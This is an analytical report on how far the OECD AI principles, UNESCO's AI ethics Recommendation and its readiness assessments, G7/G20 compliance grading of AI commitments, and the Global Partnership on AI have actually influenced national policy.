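A law may also resemble the OECD principles because the same governments and experts helped write both. This explanation fits the general principles well. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) analysed 84 documents that companies, governments and other organisations had issued by April 2019, before the OECD adopted its text. Transparency appeared in 73, justice or fairness in 68, and responsibility in 60. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published its own ethics guidelines that April, six weeks before the OECD's vote. California had passed a law in 2018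 requiring some automated accounts to disclose that they were not human, so that idea also predates the OECD principles.

Academic studies of AI principles mostly compare themes, and shared themes are weak evidence of borrowing because so many documents contain them. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) coded 36 prominent documents, including the OECD's, and found eight themes. The more recent documents tended to cover all eight. This convergence could reflect the OECD's influence, but it could also arise if the drafters were all reading one another's documents.

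Even explicit citations can leave it unclear which text influenced a policy. A guidance document from the Government of Uruguay cites UNESCO's Recommendation and then the OECD principles to support the same point about transparency. Uruguay might well have included the point even if only one of the texts had existed.

The rival explanation accounts less well for the definition. The Council of Europe's committee already had its own definition and gave it up. Legislators in Colorado and Vietnam had no part in the OECD's drafting. US officials did, so Congress may have been using a definition its own government had helped write. The EU's case falls in between. The OECD's wording does seem to have influenced laws, but the OECD deserves more credit for getting governments to agree on a definition than for inventing its content.

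Most of what makes the AI Act costly for companies did not come from the OECD principles. The act bans some uses of AI, sorts others by risk and enforces its rules with fines, none of which the OECD recommended. The act also covers the transparency, human oversight and risk management that the OECD asked for, but those ideas were already circulating widely before 2019.

### Incident definitions and monitoring

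The OECD is now trying to repeat its success by defining AI incidents. The definition it published in May 2024 covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates rights or legal obligations, or harms property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD says in the summary of its definitions report that the common terms are meant to help countries' systems work together.

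The EU AI Act's list of harms that count as "serious incidents" is very similar to the OECD's, but it sets a higher bar for most kinds of harm. EU negotiators agreed on their list in December 2023, five months before the OECD published its own, so the resemblance probably isn't due to OECD influence.

Since 2023 the OECD has also run the AI Incidents Monitor, a public database of possible incidents drawn from news reports. It is likely to miss harms that journalists did not report and to cover countries with a large press better than others. In February 2025 the OECD added a common framework for reporting incidents. The framework has 29 items, seven of them mandatory, and governments can adapt it to their own laws.

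Researchers and journalists can use the monitor freely, but there is less evidence that governments use it. In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on reporting serious incidents that encouraged alignment with the OECD's monitor and framework. Under the AI Act, however, companies report to national authorities using the act's own definition. In February 2026 the OECD presented the monitor at the New Delhi summit as a tool for interoperable reporting, according to its article *Turning AI ambition into action*. The OECD was promoting its own tool, so this is weaker evidence of government use than a regulator requiring companies to fill in the form would be.

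### Counting national policies

The OECD's broader evidence comes from a database of national AI policies that it opened in 2020 on its OECD.AI website. Twice a year, the OECD invites officials in each participating country, known as national contact points, to report new policies in a structured survey. The 2024 implementation report counted 1,020 initiatives in 70 jurisdictions, including 850 from the 46 adhering countries and the EU. Forty-one adherents had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017.

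The OECD treats these numbers as evidence that its principles are working. *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*, on the OECD's website, states that more than 1,000 reported initiatives "follow" the principles. The 2024 report presents the number of policies and their fit with the principles as a sign of adherents' commitment.

But the principles are so broad that almost any AI policy will fit them. Funding AI laboratories matches the recommendation to invest in research, and opening a coding course matches the recommendation on skills. Most governments interested in AI would do both without the OECD's advice.

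Some of the examples also predate the principles, which the OECD adopted in May 2019, so the principles could not have led to them. The 2024 report's evidence of progress on skills includes Canada's national AI strategy from 2017 and Germany's from November 2018. Its evidence on international cooperation includes an Asian and Pacific training centre for information technology that the United Nations opened in 2006.

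If every adherent reported at least one initiative, the 47 adherents averaged about 18 each and the other 23 jurisdictions about seven. This difference is weak evidence that adherence leads to more initiatives, because adherents are richer on average and have larger governments with more programmes to list.

Saudi Arabia shows that the number of policies a country lists can be a poor measure of the effect of adherence. When it adhered in June 2025, Alriyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field* reported that the country already ranked third in the OECD's policy observatory, after the United States and the United Kingdom. Adherence cannot have produced those earlier policies, though the country had backed the G20 version of the principles in 2019. Counts that governments supply may also be inflated, since officials who treat the total as a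 ranking gain by listing every small programme.

The OECD does some checking of entries, but its analysts depend on what national officials send them. For example, a national contact point added the entry for Uruguay's national strategy in July 2025, and an OECD analyst updated it a month later. A researcher who compared the database with national websites in August 2022 found that about 30 of its 814 entries were blank. Some links did not work, and she found no evidence that some listed activities, such as public consultations, had taken place. Governments had marked 48 initiatives as evaluated, but she could find only four evaluations. OECD staff replied that most of the initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020 and that it might be too early to evaluate them, although some had begun decades earlier.

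The governments' more specific reports are better evidence than the totals. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that their national strategies draw on the principles. Denmark and Ireland used them in guidelines for public offices, and Mexico in recommendations on personal data. These are plausible cases of uptake, which researchers could check by comparing the documents with the principles. But the OECD provides no earlier drafts to show what the governments would have written without the principles.

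Adherents were fairly modest about how much guidance they had received. Most of those who replied to an OECD questionnaire sent in December 2023 reported positive results from adhering. The main difficulty some of them mentioned was turning such general principles into practical measures. At least some questions drew few replies. Seventeen adherents answered one about the opportunities of generative AI, and seven answered one about its risks. One adherent wanted more work on whether the principles are effective against risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

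In 2026 the OECD tried to close part of this gap with its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI, which explains how companies can apply the principles and the OECD's standards for multinational business. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, had spent two years pressing for a strong text. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, it called the guidance useful but criticised it for failing to identify many risks to people and the environment.

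In February 2026 the OECD launched a measure that depends less on counting policies, the OECD.AI Index, which combines indicators under the five recommendations to governments. The index had been meant to inform the 2024 review of the principles but came out almost two years too late. The OECD warns that it is neither a country ranking nor an absolute measure of implementation. It covers only OECD members, all of which have adhered to the principles, so it cannot yet show whether adherents do better than countries that never endorsed them.

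## What states report about themselves: UNESCO's recommendation

The influence of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is hard to trace through the wording of laws. The Recommendation deliberately gives no single definition of AI, on the grounds that any definition would have to change with the technology, so lawmakers had no short definition to copy. Its themes, such as transparency and human oversight, also appear in dozens of other documents. Most of the evidence of its influence therefore comes from governments' reports about themselves and from national assessments that they help produce.

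### What governments agreed to

The Recommendation has 141 paragraphs, which set out four values, ten principles and eleven areas of policy. Many provisions only commit states to "encourage" or "promote" something, but some are more specific. People should be told when AI has informed a decision that affects their rights, and they should be able to learn the reasons and put their case to a staff member who can correct the decision. Users should be able to tell whether they are dealing with a living being or a machine imitating one, and to ask for a human instead. In health care, humans should always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. The Recommendation also covers AI ethics lessons at every level of education, public money for retraining workers, and guidelines on toy robots.

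UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, commissioned the recommendation in November 2019. An expert group wrote a first version in six weeks in the spring of 2020, and governments received a revised draft that September. According to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021), 48 member states (about a quarter of the total) and two observers sent written comments, and UNESCO's staff spent January and February 2021 working through them.

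All 193 members then adopted the text by acclamation, as a UNESCO booklet notes, so nobody counted votes. UNESCO recommendations have no signatories, although UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) describes the 193 as having "signed" this one. The adoption therefore shows that no government objected strongly enough to block the text, but not how many meant to act on it.

### Voluntary rules and a duty to report

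States apply the Recommendation voluntarily but have a legal duty to report on it. UNESCO's constitution, which is a treaty, requires members to submit each new recommendation to their national authorities within a year and to report on what they have done about it. UNESCO sets the timetable and the questions, and its staff combine the answers for the member states.

The best available guide to how many states report is UNESCO's Recommendation on Open Science, which the General Conference adopted in November 2021 at the same session as the AI recommendation. According to UNESCO's *A step towards global open science monitoring* (2025), 77 countries had reported on it by June 2025, while 117 of UNESCO's 194 members had not. If governments treat the AI recommendation the same way, a summary of their reports will describe a minority of members, probably those with the most to show.

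In their replies on open science, some governments described new national platforms and better coordination, while others mentioned low awareness and fragmented systems. The replies are useful to the officials who run the programme, but they do not show that the Recommendation caused any reported improvement.

### The readiness assessment and who pays for it

UNESCO has built its AI programme around two tools. The first, the readiness assessment, is a long questionnaire about how prepared a country is to govern AI ethically. An independent consultant or research organisation carries it out, supported by a national team that includes officials, UNESCO staff, academics, companies and civil society groups. The assessment produces a country report and a roadmap of suggested reforms. UNESCO does not rank the countries.

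The questions fall under five dimensions. UNESCO (2025) gave examples of what the assessments had found under each in a submission to the UN's commission on science and technology.

| Dimension | What the team looks at | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | AI strategy, data protection, procurement, public-sector capacity | Chile's ministries struggled to coordinate on sharing and managing data |
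| Social and cultural | Inclusion, public trust, environment, health | Tools trained on data from urban, French-speaking parts of Senegal did not work well elsewhere |
| Scientific and educational | Research spending, AI talent, curricula | 15% of South Africans had basic computer skills, against about 44% worldwide |
| Economic | Labour markets, investment | Indonesia spent 0.2% of GDP on research and development |
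| Technical and infrastructural | Internet access, standards, computing power | 17% of Kenya's rural population had internet access, against 44% in its cities |

Teams must answer some searching questions, including whether the national AI strategy has a budget, whether anyone has assessed how well it works, and whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in public services. But UNESCO accepts that teams cannot always answer every question, and it adapts the exercise to each project's budget.

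That budget mostly comes from outside the country. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, has funded assessments in 15 countries over three projects. Japan's government has funded 24, and the European Commission is supporting 18. If no country is counted twice, these three funders account for 57 of the programme's 70 or so countries. Governments therefore risk little of their own money by joining, so joining is weaker evidence of commitment than it would be if they paid for it themselves.

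When UNESCO published the methodology in 2023, it planned to support more than 50 countries (IT Edge News, *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*). By 2025 the assessment was under way in over 70. Fewer countries have finished it. Chile, Senegal, South Africa, Indonesia, Kenya, India, El Salvador, Cambodia and Bangladesh (UNDP, *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report*, 2025) had produced reports or findings by late 2026. Laos scheduled the launch of its report for January 2026 (UNESCO, 2026). This makes at least ten, and the true total is probably a good deal higher.

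UNESCO sometimes describes this work more ambitiously. In a review of 2024, it reported helping 60 member states integrate the Recommendation's principles into "national legislation and policies". Such help can lead to a law or only to a workshop, and the total of 60 does not distinguish between these outcomes.

The second tool, the ethical impact assessment, examines a single AI system instead of a whole country. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* describes its purpose as partly to assess whether a specific algorithm is in line with the Recommendation. The tool is mainly for public officials who are buying an AI system, and they are supposed to use it before the system goes into service. It could produce better evidence of effect than the country reports do, because outsiders can check whether an agency cancelled or redesigned a purchase after an assessment. But this tool is at an earlier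 stage, and the European Commission's project is piloting it in the same 18 countries.

### Chile, India and El Salvador after their assessments

Chile was the first country to finish, in under a year. It published its report in 2023, so it has had the longest to act. Índice Latam, the website of a Latin American AI index, reports that UNESCO hired a Chilean consulting firm, Foresight, which worked directly with a government ministry. In May 2024 the government presented an updated national AI policy and an AI bill, and UNESCO publicised both as following its recommendations.

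UNESCO plausibly influenced the updated policy. Its influence on the bill is less clear, because the bill sorts AI systems by risk and bans some uses, which is much closer to the EU's AI Act than to anything in UNESCO's text. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025. Chile did pass a new data protection law in 2024, which creates an enforcement agency and fits the assessment's findings about poor data governance. But the data protection bill had been in Congress since 2017, six years before the assessment, so UNESCO deserves the least credit for the only reform that produced both a law and an agency.

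India's report came out in February 2026 at the New Delhi summit. UNESCO worked on it for eighteen months with the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, and consulted more than 600 people in government, universities, start-ups and civil society. UNESCO (2026) lists eight recommendations, including a legal review, better coordination between the central and state governments, and attention to the environment when planning AI infrastructure.

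Several of these recommendations matched what India was already doing. One was to make more use of AIKosh, an existing government platform for sharing datasets. The government had approved the IndiaAI Mission's budget of more than 100 billion rupees in March 2024, before the assessment began. In November 2025, its AI governance guidelines called for a review of existing laws to find gaps, three months before UNESCO's report did. If India carries out the review, the report will have been at most one of the reasons. But UNESCO's consultations may also have influenced the guidelines, since the ministry that issued them was UNESCO's partner throughout.

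UNESCO's account does not mention any law, budget or agency resulting from the report, but it was written about two weeks after the launch, too early to expect any. Action on the report's less popular recommendations, such as new rules on the energy and water used by data centres, would be better evidence of its influence than another skills programme, because India was likely to fund skills programmes anyway.

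UNESCO carried out its assessment of El Salvador together with the country's National Artificial Intelligence Agency, so the agency existed before the report. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reports that the assessment credited the country for its data protection and cybersecurity laws, which must also have come first. Unlike the agency and the laws, the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026 could have resulted from the assessment. It includes the priorities that officials presented alongside the findings, such as bringing more people into science education and reaching rural areas as well as cities. Those are common aims in national strategies, and El Salvador might have chosen them without an assessment. Digital Watch does not mention a budget for them.

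All three governments helped assess themselves, so the praise in the reports is weak evidence. El Salvador's agency, for example, helped produce an assessment that was favorable to the country's institutions. The reports may still be accurate, and officials are more likely to use a report they helped write.

### What a self-report can show

These reports are most credible where governments admit weaknesses, though some weaknesses are easier to admit than others. A government that hopes for aid has good reason to report poor internet access and too few engineers, but much less reason to report that its police misuse facial recognition.

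The reports are also less independent of other evidence than they seem. UNESCO advises teams to look up national AI policies in the OECD's database, which relies on entries from government officials. In May 2026 Cambodia's national contact point added the country's UNESCO assessment to that database, as OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026). The database's list of Cambodian AI initiatives therefore includes a report that found the country had no finalised AI strategy. Anyone who counts the database's entries and cites UNESCO's reports as separate confirmation may be counting some policies twice.

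A readiness report is more useful as a baseline. If UNESCO repeated the assessment after four or five years with the same questions, readers could see what had changed, but not whether the first assessment had caused the change. Funders brought countries into the programme in batches. Japan, for instance, paid for 18 countries in its first project and six more in its second. Checking whether the countries that went first passed AI laws sooner than those still waiting might help show whether the assessment had an effect. The batches are not random, and governments with more interest in AI may have volunteered earlier, but this would be a better test than counting reports.

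UNESCO's members saw the need for something like this. The Recommendation lists ways UNESCO can help states monitor their policies, including the two tools and a method for judging how effective AI ethics policies are, both before and after they take effect. UNESCO built its programme around the two tools, neither of which measures effectiveness.

Outside reviewers have examined UNESCO as a whole, not its AI work specifically. Goitsemang (2026), in *Review of management and administration*, a report for the UN's inspection unit, concluded that UNESCO has no central system for tracking its decisions and that this weakens accountability. MOPAN (2025), a network of donor governments that evaluates international organisations, reviewed UNESCO's performance since 2019, which includes the whole period since the Recommendation was adopted. Both reviews help show how well UNESCO is run, but neither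 was designed to determine whether an assessment had changed a country's AI policy.

UNESCO's own reviews are more relevant. Its staff are using McGovern money to compare the completed assessments, follow up on them and revise the method. UNESCO also arranged a peer review at its 2025 forum on AI ethics. But the staff doing this work depend on the same donors for the next round of assessments, so they have little incentive to conclude that the reports go unread. Independent interviews with officials, like those in the study of the World Health Organization's code on hiring health workers, would be more convincing and probably not very expensive.

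In September 2026 UNESCO's director-general, Khaled El Enany, said that countries are increasingly turning the principles into policies, strategies and institutions (Qatar News Agency, *UNESCO Chief Says AI Governance Requires Combined Global Efforts*, 2026). He is very likely right that countries are writing more AI policies, but governments outside the programme are writing them too.

### Is the text too broad to breach?

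A common objection to texts like this is that they are too broad for any state to be caught breaking them. The Recommendation's clause on social scoring and mass surveillance rules out both uses, but it does not define mass surveillance, so a government can describe its cameras as targeted. The Recommendation also allows limits on human rights if they are lawful, reasonable, necessary and proportionate, and most governments would say that theirs are.

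The objection is too strong for some of the other clauses. A country that lets software make the final diagnosis in its hospitals is plainly not following the Recommendation, and neither is one whose public offices never tell people that an algorithm helped decide their case. But nobody has the job of pointing this out. An assessment team can record the practice, but the government then receives a roadmap and an offer of help.

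The programme's defenders can reply that the assessments mainly serve countries with little or no AI policy and were never meant to catch violators. Cambodia's government, for example, was still working on data protection and cybersecurity laws when its assessment appeared. Egypt already had an AI strategy, but Farahat, who led its assessment, still sees a need for comprehensive frameworks on AI governance, data protection and ethics in *Towards responsible use of artificial intelligence in science and research* (2026). The recommendation's broad text gives officials in such countries a convenient checklist, and an externally funded consultant may be the first person to ask several ministries the same questions.

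This is a good defence of the assessments, and UNESCO may have done the most in countries that had little AI policy before. Its effect is easier to judge there, although Cambodia was also taking part in regional talks on AI governance that could have led to the same laws. But the defence does not answer the critics' main worry, which is about governments that already have powerful AI systems and use them badly. Helping Cambodia write its first strategy does nothing to restrain a state that runs mass surveillance.

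### The United States and the Recommendation's reach

The United States was not a member of UNESCO when member states adopted the Recommendation. It had left at the end of 2018 and attended the negotiations only as an observer. It rejoined in July 2023, but two years later the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again on 31 December 2026.

The US departure should do limited financial damage to the AI programme. The United States was providing about 8% of UNESCO's budget when it announced it would leave, and the largest known funders of the readiness assessments are Japan, the European Commission and a private American foundation.

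The loss of reach is more serious. Once the United States has left, it will have no duty to report to UNESCO, and most of the companies that build the most capable AI models are American. China, the other leading AI power, remains a member and joined in adopting the recommendation. It will still owe UNESCO a report, which it would write itself.

The Recommendation can still affect American companies indirectly. Under one paragraph, developers based in countries that have adopted ethical standards for AI should respect those standards when they export to countries that have none. The US government has little reason to enforce this clause from outside UNESCO. Importing countries are in a better position to influence companies, because a government that requires its agencies to explain automated decisions can apply that rule to any system they buy, including American ones. Many countries in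 the assessment programme will buy foreign AI rather than make their own, so procurement rules may be the most practical way for the Recommendation to affect what companies do.

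## Scoring governments on their G7 and G20 promises about AI

UNESCO relies mostly on governments to report what they have done about its Recommendation, but outside groups grade the G7 and the G20. Every year since 1996, scholars, students and other volunteers in the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto have graded how well G7 members keep their promises, and a sister group has done the same for the G20 since 2008. Their grades suggest that governments keep their AI promises unusually well, but most of the graded promises were easy to keep, and the graders do not try to determine whether governments would have acted anyway.

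### From a communiqué to a grade

The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) contains the groups' rules. Graders first pick out the commitments in a summit's documents. A commitment has to be a public, collective and reasonably precise statement of what the members themselves will do. "We will" and "we agree" usually qualify, but "we welcome" does not. A sentence with several goals usually counts as several commitments, which is one reason the totals are so large. G7 leaders made 469 commitments at the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, and 148 at the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada.

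The G7 Research Group grades about 20 promises a year. Its manual for choosing them puts importance and a fair spread of subjects first, followed by practical criteria such as whether governments can carry out the promise within a year, whether reliable information exists and whether grading rules would be easy to write. The practical criteria are sensible for a volunteer project, but they favour promises with quick, visible results.

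The graders write rules for each chosen commitment, then search official documents and news reports for what each member did between one summit and the next. They count the EU as a member, so the G7 has eight. Full or nearly full compliance earns +1, partial or unfinished work earns 0, and failure earns −1. A member also gets −1 if a thorough search finds nothing. The group averages the members' grades and often converts the result to a percentage:

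percentage = (average grade + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

An average of 0 therefore becomes 50%. A summit would score 50% if every government left every promise half finished, so the percentage is not the share of promises kept.

### Help for small firms

At Kananaskis, G7 leaders promised to "sustain investments in AI adoption programs" for small and medium-sized firms, including support for access to computing power. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gave +1 to Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the EU, and 0 to Japan and the United States. The average across the eight members is +0.75, which converts to 87.5%, rounded to 88%.

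Seven grades of +1 and one of −1 would also have averaged 88%, so the percentage alone doesn't show whether two members were slow or one did nothing. The score also depends on when the report is written. The average on this promise was only +0.50 at the end of December 2025, and it rose over the next five months.

The promise uses the verb "sustain", so a government could comply by continuing what it was already doing. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, from Canada's industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, lists the G7's responses. Members met in December 2025 and shared "existing and planned" investments that fitted the promise. Canada's list includes $174 million over three years for AI adoption programmes. Canada hosted the summit and probably would not have proposed a promise it did not intend to fund.

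### The 92% average

In December 2025 the group's director presented *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton 2025) on the sidelines of a G7 ministers' meeting in Montreal. He reported that members had averaged 92% compliance with their AI promises since 2018, compared with 78% for promises on all subjects at all G7 summits. He concluded that what leaders promise at summits, "their governments then do back home".

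Kirton's average covers the first four commitments in the table. The others come from the groups' reports on Apulia, Kananaskis and the G20's 2023 summit in New Delhi.

| Summit | What the graded promise asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Promote retraining for new jobs, including for women and underrepresented groups | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | Keep exploring ways to share AI research and good practice, and bring international AI initiatives together | 100% |
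| Cornwall, 2021 | Aim to rally partners around an open, human-centred approach to AI before GPAI's meeting in Paris | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | Tell ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, for discussions on generative AI by the end of the year | 100% |
| Apulia, 2024 | Work to ensure that AI fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Sustain investment in programmes that help small firms adopt AI | 88% |
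| Kananaskis, 2025 | Adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems and supply chains | 88% |
| New Delhi, 2023 (G20) | Work together to promote international cooperation on AI and further discussion of its governance | 100% |

Kirton counts 57 commitments on AI that G7 leaders made from 2018 to 2024, and his average covers four of them, or 7%. His table leaves out the grade for Apulia, although Rudolph and MacKellar (2025) had published it six months earlier in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*. The omission makes little difference, since all seven G7 grades average 91%.

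The comparison with 78% is more misleading, because that figure covers decades of summits and recent ones have scored higher on almost everything. The overall average was 90% for Cornwall, 96% for Hiroshima, 92% for Apulia and 80% for Kananaskis. The AI promises beat those averages by only two to eight points. The advantage disappears if AI is grouped with other digital subjects and quantum technology. *G7 France*, a volume on the 2026 summit at Évian, reports compliance of just below 78% for the 22 graded commitments in this wider group. G7 governments seem to keep their AI promises about as reliably as their other recent ones.

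None of the eight promises would have constrained frontier AI, so a government could have earned +1 on all of them while its companies trained and released any models they liked. The Hiroshima promise came closest, because the process it started produced the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. But the leaders had promised only discussions, so they would have kept that promise even if the talks had produced no code.

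The graders tended to choose promises about spreading AI over promises about its dangers. Kirton marked eight of the 47 commitments in the Kananaskis statement on AI as recognising risks, and they graded none of them. They did not pass over any stricter rule, though, because none of the AI commitments Kirton lists would limit what a developer may build.

### What earns a +1

A government had to do little to score well on the Apulia promise on AI at work. Rudolph and MacKellar gave +1 to any member that took at least four "strong actions" in eleven months. Strong actions include funding research on how AI will change jobs, teaching children about AI, and leading a summit on AI and work. Most rich countries have enough education and employment programmes to reach four without planning anything new. Seven of the eight members got +1, and France got 0.

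The United States was one of the seven. About seven months into the period, the new Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had included measures to protect workers, and began closing federal diversity programmes. Under the grading rules, a government that acts against the promise, for example by cancelling relevant programmes, should get −1, so the American grade looks generous.

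The test for the New Delhi summit was easier still. *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra 2024) gave +1 to members that had acted both to promote international cooperation on AI and to further discussion of its governance, and a single action could satisfy both parts. All 20 members got +1, including China and Russia. The evidence for Argentina includes a seminar on web accessibility and AI, a regional conference, and a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus. That resolution could count for all 19 countries assessed, since they all belong to the General Assembly.

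### Would they have done it anyway?

The manual defines compliance as a "conscious new or altered effort", but it also counts promises that a government fulfils by chance, since it does not require "strict causality". If a government had already done, before the summit, what it promised there, it gets full marks as long as it doesn't reverse course. A state that ratified a treaty last year can therefore earn +1 by promising to ratify it this year. Verland, the invented state that commissioned its AI strategy before it endorsed any principles, would also earn +1 if it had promised to publish one.

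The graders have reasons for not investigating what caused a policy. Doing so would mean interviewing officials in eight capitals about 20 subjects a year, which volunteers can't do. And a government that keeps its word should get credit for that, whatever its motives. But this is a problem when readers take the score as evidence of the summit's influence, as Kirton encourages them to in his conclusion.

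An easy improvement would be to also grade some countries that never made the promise. Argentina's New Delhi entry also cites the adoption of the Council of Europe's AI convention in May 2024. Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay, which are not in the G20, took part in that too, and they had also joined in the General Assembly's resolution. Under the same rules, they would probably have earned +1 on a promise they never made. If most non-members scored as well as members, we could learn very little about the G20 from its 100% score.

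### What the grades are good for

This method is better than having governments assess themselves. The groups publish their grading scale, the rules for each promise and the evidence for each member, with links, so readers can check a grade and ask for a correction. They assess all members over the same period and under the same rules. The G7 group says its compliance reports receive no direct funding, which leaves it freer than UNESCO's consultants to give a government a bad mark.

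Some of the scores are low. G7 members averaged −0.38, or 31%, on their Kananaskis promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets, and the United States got −1 on putting pressure on Russia. Leaders also notice the results. Rudolph and MacKellar quote Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, telling reporters in 2015 that the University of Toronto had put Germany's compliance at 87%. A score that leaders like to quote gives them some reason to keep promises, but very little if nearly every government gets above 90%.

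Scores from different years are less comparable than the single scale makes them look. Different volunteers lead the work from year to year, and they write new rules for each promise. Four strong actions earned +1 on the Apulia promise, but one could be enough on the New Delhi promise. A drop from 94% one year to 88% the next may reflect stricter rules rather than worse behaviour.

### Shallow promises and high scores

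Downs and colleagues argued that states can comply very well with their agreements because they mostly agree to things they were going to do anyway. The AI scores fit that argument quite well. Four of the eight promises, those from Biarritz, Cornwall, Hiroshima and New Delhi, mainly asked governments to talk or cooperate with one another, and they average about 98%, compared with 86% for the four that asked for action at home. Eight scores are too few to prove much, and even the domestic promises were about things governments already wanted, such as more productive firms.

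Kirton has tried to test something similar, and his results suggest the opposite. In a section he added to the manual in March 2026, he sorts commitments by verb. Verbs such as "promote", "adopt" and "build" count as ambitious because members promise to do more than before, while "sustain", "support" and "continue" do not. In the interim grades for Kananaskis, the ambitious commitments averaged 78% and the others 35%.

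Kirton halved the scores of the unambitious commitments as a penalty for their lack of ambition, so the 35% is not a compliance rate. Without the penalty they averaged about 70%, which makes the gap between them and the ambitious commitments about eight points. For the 1996 Lyon summit, he found a larger gap, 78% against 60%.

Both gaps count against a simple version of the argument, in which weaker promises always get higher scores. But the verb is a poor guide to how much a promise requires of governments. Kirton's list classes "promote" as ambitious, yet all eight members got +1 on the Kananaskis promise to promote investment in quantum technology, which most of them were eager to do. The AI promises on energy and small firms use different verbs, "adopt" and "sustain", yet both scored 88%. Depth, as Downs and colleagues use the term, depends on what a government would have done without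 the promise, and the wording can't show that.

The same reports also cover more demanding promises. At Apulia the leaders promised to make about $50 billion in loans available to Ukraine by the end of the year, and all eight members got +1. They averaged 50% on their statement that more money and action were needed to help countries adapt to climate change. So G7 governments keep only some of their expensive promises, and the grades can reflect this. No AI promise on the G7's list names a sum of money, so the graders have had nothing comparable to assess. The next report is unlikely to change this. *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026) reports that the leaders made 172 commitments at Évian in June 2026, but few on AI itself.

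## A case history of the Global Partnership on AI

G7 governments received high ratings for their promise to rally partners before the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) met in Paris in 2021. But in 2023 GPAI's members failed to agree on new terms for its secretariat. In 2024 they merged it with the OECD's AI work, making it the only one of the five bodies that its members have had to rebuild.

### A climate panel for AI

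France and Canada announced in June 2018 that they would set up an International Panel on AI, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They wanted it to resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body in which scientists assess climate research for governments.

The fullest account of what happened next is Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) by Andrew Wyckoff, who used to run the OECD directorate responsible for AI. He saw much of the story firsthand, but from the OECD's side.

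Wyckoff describes motives that had little to do with science. Canada had famous AI researchers and an AI industry in Montreal, in a politically important province. President Macron wanted more French influence over the technology. Both governments also saw the panel as a check on the free-market approach of the United States, the only G7 country that did not support the plan at the 2019 Biarritz summit.

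The United States joined in 2020 after all, partly to influence the new body and partly to build a coalition that left out China. The Trump administration disliked the resemblance to the climate panel, so the "panel" became a "partnership". The administration also supported putting the secretariat at the OECD and using the OECD AI Principles as the foundation.

When GPAI launched on 15 June 2020, its founders still disagreed about how independent it should be. Canada and France had hoped for an independent institution that they would lead, while the United States wanted one that worked closely with the OECD. They did not settle the matter for another four years.

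### Two centres and a changing host

A council of governments made GPAI's major decisions. According to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, a steering committee below the council, with five government and six non-government members, drew up work plans and created working groups. About 150 experts served in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

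The OECD provided the secretariat, but two national centres gave the experts most of their help. The International Centre of Expertise in Montreal on Artificial Intelligence (CEIMIA) supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance. A centre in Paris at Inria, France's research institute for digital science, supported the other two groups.

The chair changed hands regularly, and the country hosting the yearly summit got most of the attention.

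| Host or chair | Meeting | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Montreal, December 2020, online | GPAI held its first summit |
| France | Paris, 2021, partly online | The working groups and centres stayed the same |
| Japan | Tokyo, 2022 | The summit was fully in person; a year later members picked Tokyo for a third centre, on generative AI |
| India | New Delhi, December 2023 and July 2024 | Members set up a group to rethink GPAI, then announced the merger |
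| Serbia | Late 2024 | Serbia was the first new chair after the merger |
| Singapore and Korea | New Delhi, February 2026 | Malta and Saudi Arabia joined |

Before 2023 the hosts changed little apart from the venue. CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, reports in its *Activity Report* (2025), which covers the period to March 2024, that it helped organise all four yearly summits, including nine sessions in Tokyo and seven in New Delhi. This kept the programme consistent across hosts, but also meant that a Canadian centre ran much of a meeting that other countries hosted.

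India had the most influence of any chair, mainly because the secretariat agreement expired during its term. Since the merger, members have sometimes paired a chair from an OECD country with one from outside the OECD. India shared the chair for the rest of 2024 with the Slovak Republic, which was already chairing the OECD's working party on AI, and Singapore and Korea shared it in 2026.

### Who paid for it

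Canada's federal government committed C$10 million over five years to the Montreal centre, according to Research Money's *Business Scale-up and Productivity program*. Research Money's *Forum IA Quebec* puts combined federal and provincial investment in responsible AI, including the centre, at C$15 million.

Most of Ottawa's share probably went to Montréal International, which promotes investment in the city. Canada Economic Development for Quebec Regions' *Grants and Contributions* lists C$8.8 million for the organisation to help establish a new international AI organisation in Montréal. The record does not name CEIMIA, but the July 2020 start date and the purpose fit. The agreement was due to end in March 2025, but the agency extended it by six months.

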